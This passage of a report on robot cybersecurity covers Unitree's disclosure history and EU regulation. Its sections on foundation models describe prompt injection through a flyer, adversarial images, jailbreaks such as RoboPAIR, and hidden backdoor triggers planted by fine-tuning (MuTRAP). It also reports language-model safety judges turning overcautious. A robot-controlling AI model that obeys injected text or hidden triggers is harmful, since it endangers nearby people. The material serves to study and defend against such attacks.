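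AI tools have probably changed the situation most for flaws that are already published. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which AI systems rebuilt working exploits for known vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.77 each. Owners who are slow to install a fix therefore get less protection from coordinated disclosure than they used to, even when the researcher has withheld the exploit code.

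Makers can use such tools too, with the advantage of seeing their own source code. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported on 2 December 2026 that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when simply pointed at a program's code. The programs were not robot software, but the open service on the Hookii mower was a far more obvious mistake than most of those bugs. A maker that had looked for it before selling the mower would almost certainly have found it, with or without AI.

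### How many robot flaws get fixed

Three robots are too few to represent the market, but the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, has made a wider count. On 2 December 2026 it opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. VicOne, a company that sells security for vehicles, helped build the database. Its researchers also organise the Robotic Hacking Village, which introduces itself with the words "Hackers have broken cars. Now we're hacking robots." Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the Robotic Hacking Community's first results, which cover data up to 16 November.

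| Finding | Records | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 | 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Attack possible over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 255 specific to robots | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 255 specific to robots | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 255 specific to robots | 31.8% |

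The 1,134 records include AI software, which often runs on servers and has no hardware for an attacker to touch. The 79.1% figure is therefore weak evidence about robots. The 167 robot flaws that need no login are better evidence, and are consistent with what Alias Robotics and IOActive found. The judgement about physical safety is the group's own and is not based on proven attacks.

About half of the robot flaws have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Some of the remaining robot flaws may also have been fixed, since a company can repair a product without announcing it. Even so, the gap is large, because a company that runs AI software on its own servers can replace it there, while a robot maker may have to write firmware for several models and then get owners to install it.

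These percentages are based on records of published flaws, so they do not show what share of robots an attacker could take over. A robot that nobody has examined does not appear in the records, and a popular research target can appear many times. The count will also miss flaws that researchers keep out of the official registers. Alias Robotics and IOActive decided not to request the usual CVE identification numbers for their 38, because they thought the CVE system did little to get products repaired.

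### Unitree, from silence to a bounty

Researchers have examined Unitree's robots especially closely. The company, founded in Hangzhou in 2016, sells four-legged robots and comparatively cheap humanoids. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). Its security record is therefore better documented than its competitors', but not necessarily worse.

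In May 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre told Unitree about a flaw in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. The flaw let anyone nearby take full control of the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. All of these robots relied on the same secret keys, which Makris had found. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the official US record of the flaw, the firmware of all Unitree models comes from one codebase. The researchers warned that an infected robot could find others within radio range and take them over without further help from the attacker.

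Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July, and they published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He and Finisterre had tried to warn the force before publication but got no answer. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use a separate Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, but said they would have to hack the robot to really secure it.

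The next researchers had a different experience. Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng, who also contributed to the study of the three consumer robots, bought a Go2 in October 2025 and found two more ways to take it over. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) gives a dated account of Unitree's response. The company replied the day after Laflamme's first message, reproduced both attacks within three weeks, and opened a formal disclosure programme on 19 November. It released a fix on 24 February 2026, almost four months after the first report. During the process, a private link to the technical report, which the researchers had given only to Unitree, appeared on social media. They had it removed and believed that the person who posted it had made an honest mistake.

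Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 humanoid and found two routes to full control. One required access to the robot's internal network. The other started over Bluetooth and depended on a mistake in Unitree's online service, which gave any customer with an account a robot's secret key, even if they didn't own the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree corrected the service within about two months and paid a $5,000 bounty. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts Laflamme's total bounties for the work at $6,700.

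| Flaws | Reported | Unitree's response | Published | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth flaw in four models | May 2025 | Stopped answering in July | September 2025 | Promised nine days after publication |
| Two flaws in the Go2 | October 2025 | Replied the next day | February 2026 | Sent out three days before publication, but not for every version |
| Two flaws in the G1 | About May 2026 | Worked with the researcher and paid him | August 2026 | Online service in July, firmware apparently in September |

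The fix to the online service protected most owners at once, as Subaru's repair of its web portal had, but it left the flaws in the robots. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the attack still worked for someone who had an account linked to the robot or had already obtained its key. A day after Laflamme published, owners had no confirmed firmware version to install. Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it.

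### Is Unitree learning?

Unitree has learned to respond, going from ignoring researchers to paying one in little more than a year. General Motors took almost five years to protect the Impala, though it had the harder task of inventing a way to update cars already on the road. The best evidence for Unitree's change comes from Laflamme, whom the company paid for the later work. But he also wrote that its security team was stretched extremely thin and needed more people, and he published the flaws in detail.

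There is less evidence that Unitree has learned to build robots without such flaws. In both 2025 and 2026, researchers got in through the Bluetooth function for setting up Wi-Fi, and both times they warned that the attack could spread from robot to robot. The later attack was considerably harder, because Laflamme had to combine several mistakes in the robot and the online service, whereas the shared keys had been enough in 2025. But one of those mistakes was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has reserved space for. The same type of mistake had let the university researchers into the Impala.

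In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the Go2, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and no known use by attackers. The listed versions have lower numbers than the one Unitree released in February, so owners who had kept their robots up to date may already have been safe.

Unitree may have changed for reasons other than the warnings. Laflamme notes that the company was planning to sell shares on the Shanghai stock exchange at a valuation of about $7 billion and had started to sell humanoids through Amazon. Such a company has more to lose than a small supplier of laboratory equipment if attackers publicly take control of its robots. The September 2025 publicity, the planned share sale and the growing number of ordinary customers could each have prompted the change, and nobody outside the company can say which mattered most.

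Some of the openness is also deliberate. Laflamme expects one of his Go2 flaws to remain in the EDU version, which Unitree sells for teaching and research, because customers need the functions involved. Robotics engineer Lin Yipei says in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots had gone to research, education and consumers in the previous year, and that makers often leave remote login and low-level control switched on to help developers. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before a sale, but if Unitree did the same, students who want to write new walking programs would lose a great deal. The danger comes when someone puts the same robot in a hotel lobby or on a police patrol, where nobody needs those functions but a stranger can still reach them.

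### What other makers do when someone reports a flaw

Unitree is now ahead of some competitors in security. Qiao found in December 2025 that Unitree had set up a security department, while Deep Robotics and EngineAI had not. Researchers at the security company Darknavy had taken control of a Deep Robotics product within an hour. Hypershell, whose exoskeleton had twelve vulnerabilities rated high or critical, told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

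Other companies at least accept vulnerability reports. AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), released on 4 September, covers humanoids, industrial robots and cleaning robots. UBTECH, one of the makers in IOActive's 2017 study, now accepts reports by email, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out a permanent bounty programme. Boston Dynamics' *Vulnerability Reporting* terms bar researchers from disrupting products or data that belong to others.

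That last condition matters more for robots than for a single computer program. Researchers testing the Hookii mower reached a live server used by hundreds of other people's robots, which a maker could reasonably regard as an intrusion. But the shared login details were among the most serious flaws, and it was hard to confirm how they affected the fleet without looking at the server. Makers could resolve this by giving researchers a few test robots and a separate copy of the server.

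A policy is also easy to publish, and none of these pages shows how quickly a company fixes flaws. A case involving Shark, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, is better evidence. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the digital certificate in one Shark vacuum could be used to command others. On a second vacuum that he owned, he could reach the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Over 24 hours, he saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million machines in one region of the cloud service, and about 674,000 of those machines responded in a way that suggested they had the command function. He did not take over any of them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Shark had corrected the permissions on its servers by 20 July 2026 and that owners did not have to do anything.

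Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Someone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in, and an attacker on the network could lock out the real operator. INCIBE's advisory lists no solution, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. An attacker has to get onto the robot's network first, which gives some protection in a guarded base but less on patrol, because the network moves with the robot.

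### Demonstrations, accidents and attacks

The published accounts of these flaws all describe tests by researchers, and none reports an injury. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. Laflamme tested how his G1 attack spread between two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse full of them.

Some demonstrations leave little doubt that an attacker could hurt someone. A Darknavy researcher took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute in front of a reporter from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The robot stopped responding to its controller and, on the researcher's command, rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. Paganini quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could switch off a G1's collision detection or replace its AI models. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds, enough to injure a child it walks into.

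Strangers have also attacked robots in people's homes. In May 2024, they took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities and shouted racist abuse through the loudspeakers, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported later that year. One of the machines chased its owner's dog. The attacks caused distress but no injuries, and a vacuum cleaner is too small to do much damage. The attackers apparently wanted to frighten people for fun. This suggests that some people will attack robots even without a financial motive, which car hackers seem to lack.

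Robots have hurt people without any known attack. A robot killed a worker at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Alabama when it restarted unexpectedly. Qiao reports that an out-of-control robot injured an employee's foot at an unnamed company, and that a four-legged robot slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. No one has described either of the incidents Qiao reports as an attack, and a software or operator error is far more likely. But if a robot keeps no record of who sent its last commands, an investigator may be unable to rule out an attack.

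## What do foundation models add to the problem?

A stranger can take over a robot that has a factory password or an open Bluetooth function, whether or not the robot uses AI. Firms that build robots around foundation models face these problems and some new ones, because an attacker may be able to change what such a robot does without breaking into it.

### From a sentence to a movement

A vision-language-action model receives pictures from the robot's cameras and an instruction such as "put the brackets in the tray". Software splits each picture into small squares and the instruction into words or parts of words, then converts each piece into a list of numbers. The model, a neural network trained on text, images and recordings of robots at work, uses these lists to calculate a movement that fits the scene and the instruction. In one common design, each movement consists of seven numbers: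 three for how far the gripper should travel, three for how far it should turn, and one for opening or closing it. The model chooses each number from 256 possible values, much as a chatbot chooses its next word. The robot moves a little, the cameras take new pictures, and the model calculates the next movement.

A conventional controller turns these numbers into motion. It works out the angle each joint needs, compares that with the actual angle hundreds of times a second or more, and adjusts the motor current. Feng and colleagues place the model in a layer for algorithms and decisions. Below that layer are the operating system, drivers and messaging software, with the sensors and motors at the bottom.

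Some robots use a language model only as a planner. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how such a planner turns a request for a sliced apple into steps like finding the apple, putting it on the cutting board and finding a knife. Other software then carries out each step.

Google DeepMind's latest system combines the two approaches. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it on 10 November as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, humanoid robots made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*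 (2026), gives a success rate of 96% and notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts or the robots' speed. The success rate measures how well the robots did the job, but not how serious a failure could be, which could range from a dropped bracket to an injured worker.

### Signs that give orders

A conventional robot receives commands and measurements through separate channels, so a false reading from its laser scanner can mislead it about a distance but can't give it a new task. A vision-language-action model processes its owner's words and the words on a poster together, with no reliable way to separate them. Robots that use these models are therefore vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in the text, images or audio that a model receives so that it follows them instead of its user's.

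VicOne, the vehicle security company that helped build the database of robot flaws, demonstrated this on a real four-legged robot at a Taiwanese security conference in 2026. Its researchers had trained the robot to take a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to draw a heart with its front legs when it saw a smiling woman. When they laid a flyer with certain words in bold over the woman's picture, the robot raised its fists (iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*). Because VicOne had trained the model itself, the demonstration does not prove that a particular product is vulnerable. But UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes academic research that found the same weakness.

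The stickers that fooled a Tesla in 2020 made the car misread a speed limit. Written instructions within a robot's view can go further and replace its goal. Authentication is the obvious remedy for a robot that obeys strangers over Bluetooth, but it doesn't help much here because a camera image doesn't show who put up a poster. The maker can't have the robot ignore all text either, since it may need to read labels and "wet floor" signs.

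Attackers can also mislead a model without using words. An adversarial input is a picture or sound to which an attacker has made calculated changes, often too small for a person to notice, to alter the model's output. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* that neural networks are susceptible to such inputs because they often respond to small changes in an almost linear way. The effects of many tiny changes can then add up.

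Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers, and a slight change to any one of them moves the model's score for "the path is clear" up or down by 0.0001. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.04 (√150,000 × 0.0001). An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move it by 15 (150,000 × 0.0001), almost 400 times as much. Engineers who test a camera with random noise to imitate dirt or poor light could therefore miss this weakness. Real networks are only roughly linear, and an attacker with a printed poster can't control every number in the picture, so attacks in the physical world usually need larger, more visible changes.

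### Nothing complete to test against

Safety engineers normally test a function against a specification. They can specify that a robot must stop within half a second when a person enters a marked area. But nobody can list everything a robot should and shouldn't do when its owner asks it to tidy the kitchen. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but dangerous onto someone's hand (GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*). The robot's movement may be almost the same in both.

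More testing only partly makes up for the missing specification. If a robot completes n randomly chosen tasks without doing anything dangerous, engineers can be 95% confident that it would do something dangerous in fewer than about 3/n of such tasks. To support a rate below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tasks with no dangerous behavior. This calculation holds only if future tasks resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will look for a task that doesn't.

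Repairing a model is harder than repairing most software. Once engineers had found the open port in the Jeep's radio, they could close it. A model's response to a request depends on millions or billions of numbers, so there may be no single mistake to correct. The maker can train the model further or filter its inputs, but an attacker may still succeed by rewording the request. Further training can also change behaviour that engineers have already tested. VicOne's chief executive told iThome that there is also no system for tracking flaws in models like the one for software vulnerabilities.

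Models can still become much harder to trick. Google DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. These scores don't apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the robots' arms.

A 0.5% failure rate is very good for a robot that seldom meets an attacker. But if each attack independently had a 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Other people could then copy the successful request.

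### Models from somebody else

Many robot makers get their base model from another company. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics*, advertises its models as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". The company's partners include Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, which has announced plans to use the models in its Atlas humanoid (Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* (2026)). Agile Robots has also agreed to adopt them. It has installed more than 20,000 robotics systems, according to *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid* (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026), though not all of these will necessarily use Gemini.

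An attack that works on one maker's fleet may therefore work on other makers' robots too, unless the way they have adapted the model blocks it. But a shared supplier can afford more security staff than a small robot company and can improve the model for every customer at once.

An attacker can tamper with a robot's behaviour without access to the supplier. Robot companies often adapt a general model to a job such as kitchen work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if an attacker supplies those examples or carries out the fine-tuning. The attacker plants a hidden trigger word that makes the model produce a harmful plan for the robot. The model behaves normally until someone uses that word.

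The team at Binghamton University tested this on seven open language models. When the instruction contained a trigger, the models wrote all the harmful steps in 97% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, they behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time. The researchers also ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a household simulator. On average, the tampered planners completed slightly more tasks than the clean ones, so a buyer comparing them on performance might have chosen the tampered version.

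The high success rates come from written plans, not from robots in motion, although the team did demonstrate a real robot arm making a cutting movement with a toy knife on a toy hand. The models were also fairly small, and even the clean planners completed only 37% to 69% of the simulated tasks on average. Researchers have since extended hidden triggers to vision-language-action models in an attack called BadVLA (VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain*).

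Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the Binghamton researchers, said that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use one trained by a third party. Patel (2026) quotes him in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* and stresses that the team deliberately tampered with the model, and that adding a word to an ordinary robot's instructions would not have the same effect. The attacker needs access to the training and, later, a way to get the trigger into an instruction. A list of components like the one the FDA requires for medical devices could record who trained and fine-tuned a model. It would help owners find affected robots after someone discovered a trigger, but it would not reveal the trigger.

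### A second model to check the first

The Binghamton team presented a defence alongside the attack at IROS 2026, a major robotics conference. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes the defence, which uses a second language model to judge each step of a plan before the robot carries it out. The defence also keeps a record of where relevant objects are and what has happened to them. This record matters when each step looks harmless alone. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, put the cup on a table and later use it to serve coffee.

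The researchers tested the defence by inserting harmful behaviour into 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator, sometimes spreading it over many steps. They tried six language models as judges. When the judges read a whole plan at once, at least 90% of their alarms were correct, but the weakest judge found only 51% of the harmful plans, while the best found 96%.

Checking step by step helped the three weaker judges find more harmful plans, but it made the other three overcautious. Some of them flagged a robot for walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. For one model, Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%.

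False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use, where almost all plans are harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones. If ten plans in 100,000 are harmful, it will catch nine or ten of them and stop about 2,000 harmless ones, so owners might soon switch the judge off.

The defence also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and has accurate information about where things are. A judge that uses the same base model as the planner could share its weaknesses, much as two identical valves can fail from the same cause. The researchers did not report testing the defence on the planners they had tampered with, so it is reasonable to expect it to work against hidden triggers, but they have not shown that it does.

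### Okay or deny

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure both how well models resist attacks and how useful they remain. Its 18 categories of harm come from accident reports, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and two robot safety standards, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work close to people. The categories include collisions, excessive force and crushing, but also theft and secret filming.

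The benchmark has 590 images, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. For one image, the requests are to smash a water bottle against a counter and to put it in a drawer. The model receives an image and one of its two requests, and outputs "okay" or "deny".

The researchers first gave five models the requests without any attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the largest share of harmful requests (98.3%) but also accepted the smallest share of harmless ones (94.9%), which suggests a trade-off between security and usefulness. GPT 5.4 Nano came close to avoiding this trade-off, rejecting 96.2% of the harmful requests and accepting 99.5% of the harmless ones.

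They then attacked Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an earlier version of the model that kept track of the job at Mercedes-Benz. They used four jailbreaks, which reword or frame a request to get past a model's safety training. One was RoboPAIR, a language model that writes such requests automatically. In 2024 its developers reported a 100% success rate against the systems they tested, including robot dogs (Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*). The table gives results for the 90 images made for the benchmark. Of the two defences, one adds a written safety instruction, and the other, RoboGuard, checks plans against safety rules and a description of the surroundings.

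| | No defence | Safety instruction | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the strongest attack | 94.4% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Success of RoboPAIR | 81.1% | 75.6% | 31.1% |
| Success of the third attack | 7.8% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Success of the fourth attack | 6.7% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Security rate (average share of attacks resisted) | 52.5% | 56.7% | 65.0% |
| Harmless requests accepted | 93.3% | 90.0% | 100% |

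RoboGuard appears to improve both security and usefulness, but its security rate is an average over four attacks. The strongest attack worked just as often with RoboGuard as without it, and an attacker can choose that one. Security evaluations of robots should also include the result for the strongest attack.

The results also varied a lot between sets of images. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded in 29% of cases on one set and 99% on another. The safety instruction reduced usefulness only slightly. It lowered acceptance of harmless requests on only one of the six sets, the one in the table, by three requests out of 90.

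These tests used no robot or simulator. A model that answers "okay" might still fail to carry out the harmful task, and a robot with a continuous view of the room might detect a danger that a single picture doesn't show.

A test on real robot arms was less reassuring about how often models refuse. In September 2026 the organisation Robocurve asked three AI models to carry out five hazardous tasks with two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. Robocurve made no attempt to disguise the requests.

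That is a refusal rate of 7%, compared with 88% to 98% for plain harmful requests in the benchmark by Yeke and colleagues. The models and tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The gap may exist because the benchmark told the models to decide whether to accept each request, while a model controlling an arm may never make that decision. A model that can only output movements may also have no way to refuse in words. Either way, a model's good behaviour in a text test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it controls a robot.

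### Ordinary flaws around the model

An attacker who can log in to a robot doesn't need to trick its model. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten vulnerabilities, which it calls the "Ten Sins", in a real Unitree Go2 robot, its phone app and its online service. Nearly all were familiar flaws, such as a fixed password, secret keys stored in the software and unprotected access to the firmware. The exception was that the language model applied its safety rules inconsistently across languages.

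The researchers concluded that the dominant risks came from the systems around the model. That is convincing for the Go2, where several of the flaws could give an attacker control of the robot however well the model behaved. Risks from the model may matter more in a robot whose model directly controls its arms. The count of ten flaws also depends partly on where the team looked, and most of the parts it examined were outside the model. Still, a maker with a limited budget should replace a fixed password before it defends against subtle changes to camera images, because the password takes far less skill to exploit.

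### Limits the model can't change

Feng and colleagues recommend combining checks on a model's plans with hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. In the strongest version of this defence, a separate safety controller enforces limits on speed, force and working area, and the model can't change those limits. If the robot exceeds one, the controller cuts power to the motors or applies the brakes. The warehouse robot could have a controller like this.

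This again gives engineers a specification they can test. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The controller needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and about 0.15 metres while braking. The controller must therefore act when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. The calculation is the same whether a model error, a malicious poster or a hidden trigger caused the arm's movement.

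ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure that a robot may apply when it touches people as part of its work, based on what the human body can tolerate. These limits work less well once the robot picks something up. If a gripper pushes with a force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, over an area of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre. If the same force acts through a blade with an edge of 0.01 square centimetres, the pressure is 1,000 times higher. A controller that measures only the force in the robot's joints gets the same reading in both cases.

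| What an attacker makes the robot do | Do limits on speed, force and space stop it? |
|---|---|
| Swing its arm at someone at high speed | Yes |
| Crush someone against a wall | Yes, if the force limit is low enough |
| Leave its working area | Yes, if the controller has a reliable way to know its position |
| Cut someone with a knife | Only if the limits keep the person out of reach |
| Pour hot water on someone's hand | No, if the robot may pour water there |
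| Throw away someone's medicine | No |
| Block an emergency exit inside its working area | No |
| Film people secretly | No |

Altaweel and colleagues carried out the medicine example on a real robot. It put a medicine container into a box and then threw the box away, using movements that would be normal when tidying up. Their language-model judges detected this kind of harm, the loss of important items, less reliably than fires or poisoning. The attacks on the OpenPilot driving software got past fixed limits in the same way.

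Separate limits also have drawbacks. A robot that moves slowly enough to be harmless may be too slow to be worth using, and one that lifts patients can't have a very low force limit. Cutting the power is also less safe for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to the floor, because the humanoid may fall on someone. This matters more as models begin to control whole bodies, a development that *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced in July.

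The safety controller can also become a target, as the attack on the Saudi refinery showed, so the controller should accept no changes over the robot's ordinary network. Makers also must not let the model choose between a slow mode for working near people and a fast mode for an empty room, because an attacker who misleads the model could then make the robot run in fast mode near people.

For harms that depend on what an object is or where it ends up, makers need other measures. They can fit a gripper that can't hold a knife, keep medicines in a locked cupboard, or require a person to confirm certain actions. Each measure makes the robot less versatile, and versatility is the reason to use a foundation model. The loss is small on a car production line, where the robot handles known brackets in a known place and engineers can keep people out of its way. The loss is greater in a home, because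 people, knives and hot water are within the robot's reach and much of its work is moving them or moving around them.

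## Which rules already make robot makers plan for attackers?

Robot makers mostly fall under laws written for machines, connected products or AI in general. The European Union's laws are the most detailed. A few of their requirements already apply, and most of the others take effect in 2027 or 2028.

| EU rule | Robots it covers | Applies from | Penalty | Names attacks on the AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
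| Security rules for radio equipment | Internet-connected robots with a radio | 1 August 2025 | Set by each country | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Connected robots, including those already sold | 11 September 2026 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Industrial robots and many others, but not most household appliances | 20 January 2027 | Set by each country | No |
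| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Connected robots put on the market from then on | 11 December 2027 | As for reporting | No |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Robots whose AI counts as high-risk | By 2 August 2028 | Set by each country | It should, but nobody has published the final text |

The radio rules cover network harm, privacy and fraud, not injuries. The Cyber Resilience Act will replace them on 11 December 2027, according to *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*, a notice from CAICT, a Chinese research institute.

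### Machines that must withstand malicious attempts

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies to anyone who sells machines in the EU, wherever they make them. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also relied on what was reasonably foreseeable, and companies could use that wording to justify doing nothing. Robot makers will find that harder in 2027, because researchers have published working attacks on several kinds of robot.

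A separate clause covers what the regulation calls corruption. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against accidental or intentional changes. The warehouse robot that let any phone shrink its braking zone over Bluetooth would fail this requirement. The machine must also record evidence of every intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not. These records would help investigators tell an attack from a fault, which they may be unable to do today.

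Losing the connection to a network or a wireless control must not lead to a hazardous situation, which indirectly covers jamming. If a machine learns or works with some autonomy, its control system must not let it act beyond a "defined task and movement space". A maker can meet this requirement for a robot on a production line, but hardly for a household robot that takes open-ended requests.

An independent body has to assess any machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function, such as detecting people. A maker can avoid this assessment by using a conventional controller for safety functions, which is also good engineering. The wording doesn't make clear whether the requirement covers a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

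The regulation does not cover machines specially designed for military or police use, or for temporary research use in laboratories. An ordinary four-legged robot does not become exempt just because a police force buys it. The regulation also excludes household appliances that come under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. That group probably includes robot vacuum cleaners, but it is less clear whether it includes a humanoid that does housework.

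Robots on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay there, but new units of an old design generally have to comply, much as UN Regulation 155 eventually covered old car models still in production. Each country sets its own penalties, which may include criminal ones for serious infringements. National authorities can also have a machine withdrawn or recalled if it presents a risk to health and safety, even if it meets all the requirements and hasn't hurt anyone.

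Manufacturers have tried to delay parts of the regulation. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published exactly a year before the regulation starts to apply, asked the European Commission to postpone the corruption clause and a related duty to keep logs until the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. It argued that the requirements were unclear, that the standards explaining them would not be available until late 2026, and that companies might have to redesign and certify the same machine twice. Industry groups also wanted at least two more years before independent assessment of AI safety functions became compulsory. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed both requests.

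The manufacturers' complaint about standards is reasonable, because a small company can't easily tell what "adequately protected" means without a standard. But the date is still 20 January 2027, according to both the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* and the Swedish institute RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*.

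### Twenty-four hours to report an attack

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security, as well as cars and medical devices, which have their own rules (UN Regulation 155 for cars). It also covers online services that the maker designed and that the product needs for one of its functions. Covering these services is important for robots, as the flaws in Hookii's and Shark's servers showed.

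The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A maker that learns strangers are using a flaw to drive its robot lawnmowers, for example, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller description within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users. These duties apply to robots sold years ago as well as new ones.

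They apply only to flaws that attackers have exploited and to severe security incidents. Attacks like those on Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in 2024 would now trigger them, but a researcher's test on their own Unitree robot would not.

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must assess security risks during design, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, set them up securely by default, and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. Hypershell could not lawfully keep turning away researchers' reports about new exoskeletons sold in the EU.

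Makers must fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be used for less time. They must also tell buyers when this support ends and keep each security update available for at least ten years. An industrial robot can easily outlast five years of support. A robot put on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies it after that date.

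The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is larger. Small companies do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Makers of most products can declare compliance without an outside assessor, but authorities can buy robots anonymously to inspect and test them. Car approval authorities, by contrast, mainly judge how a company works.

### Is the AI model covered?

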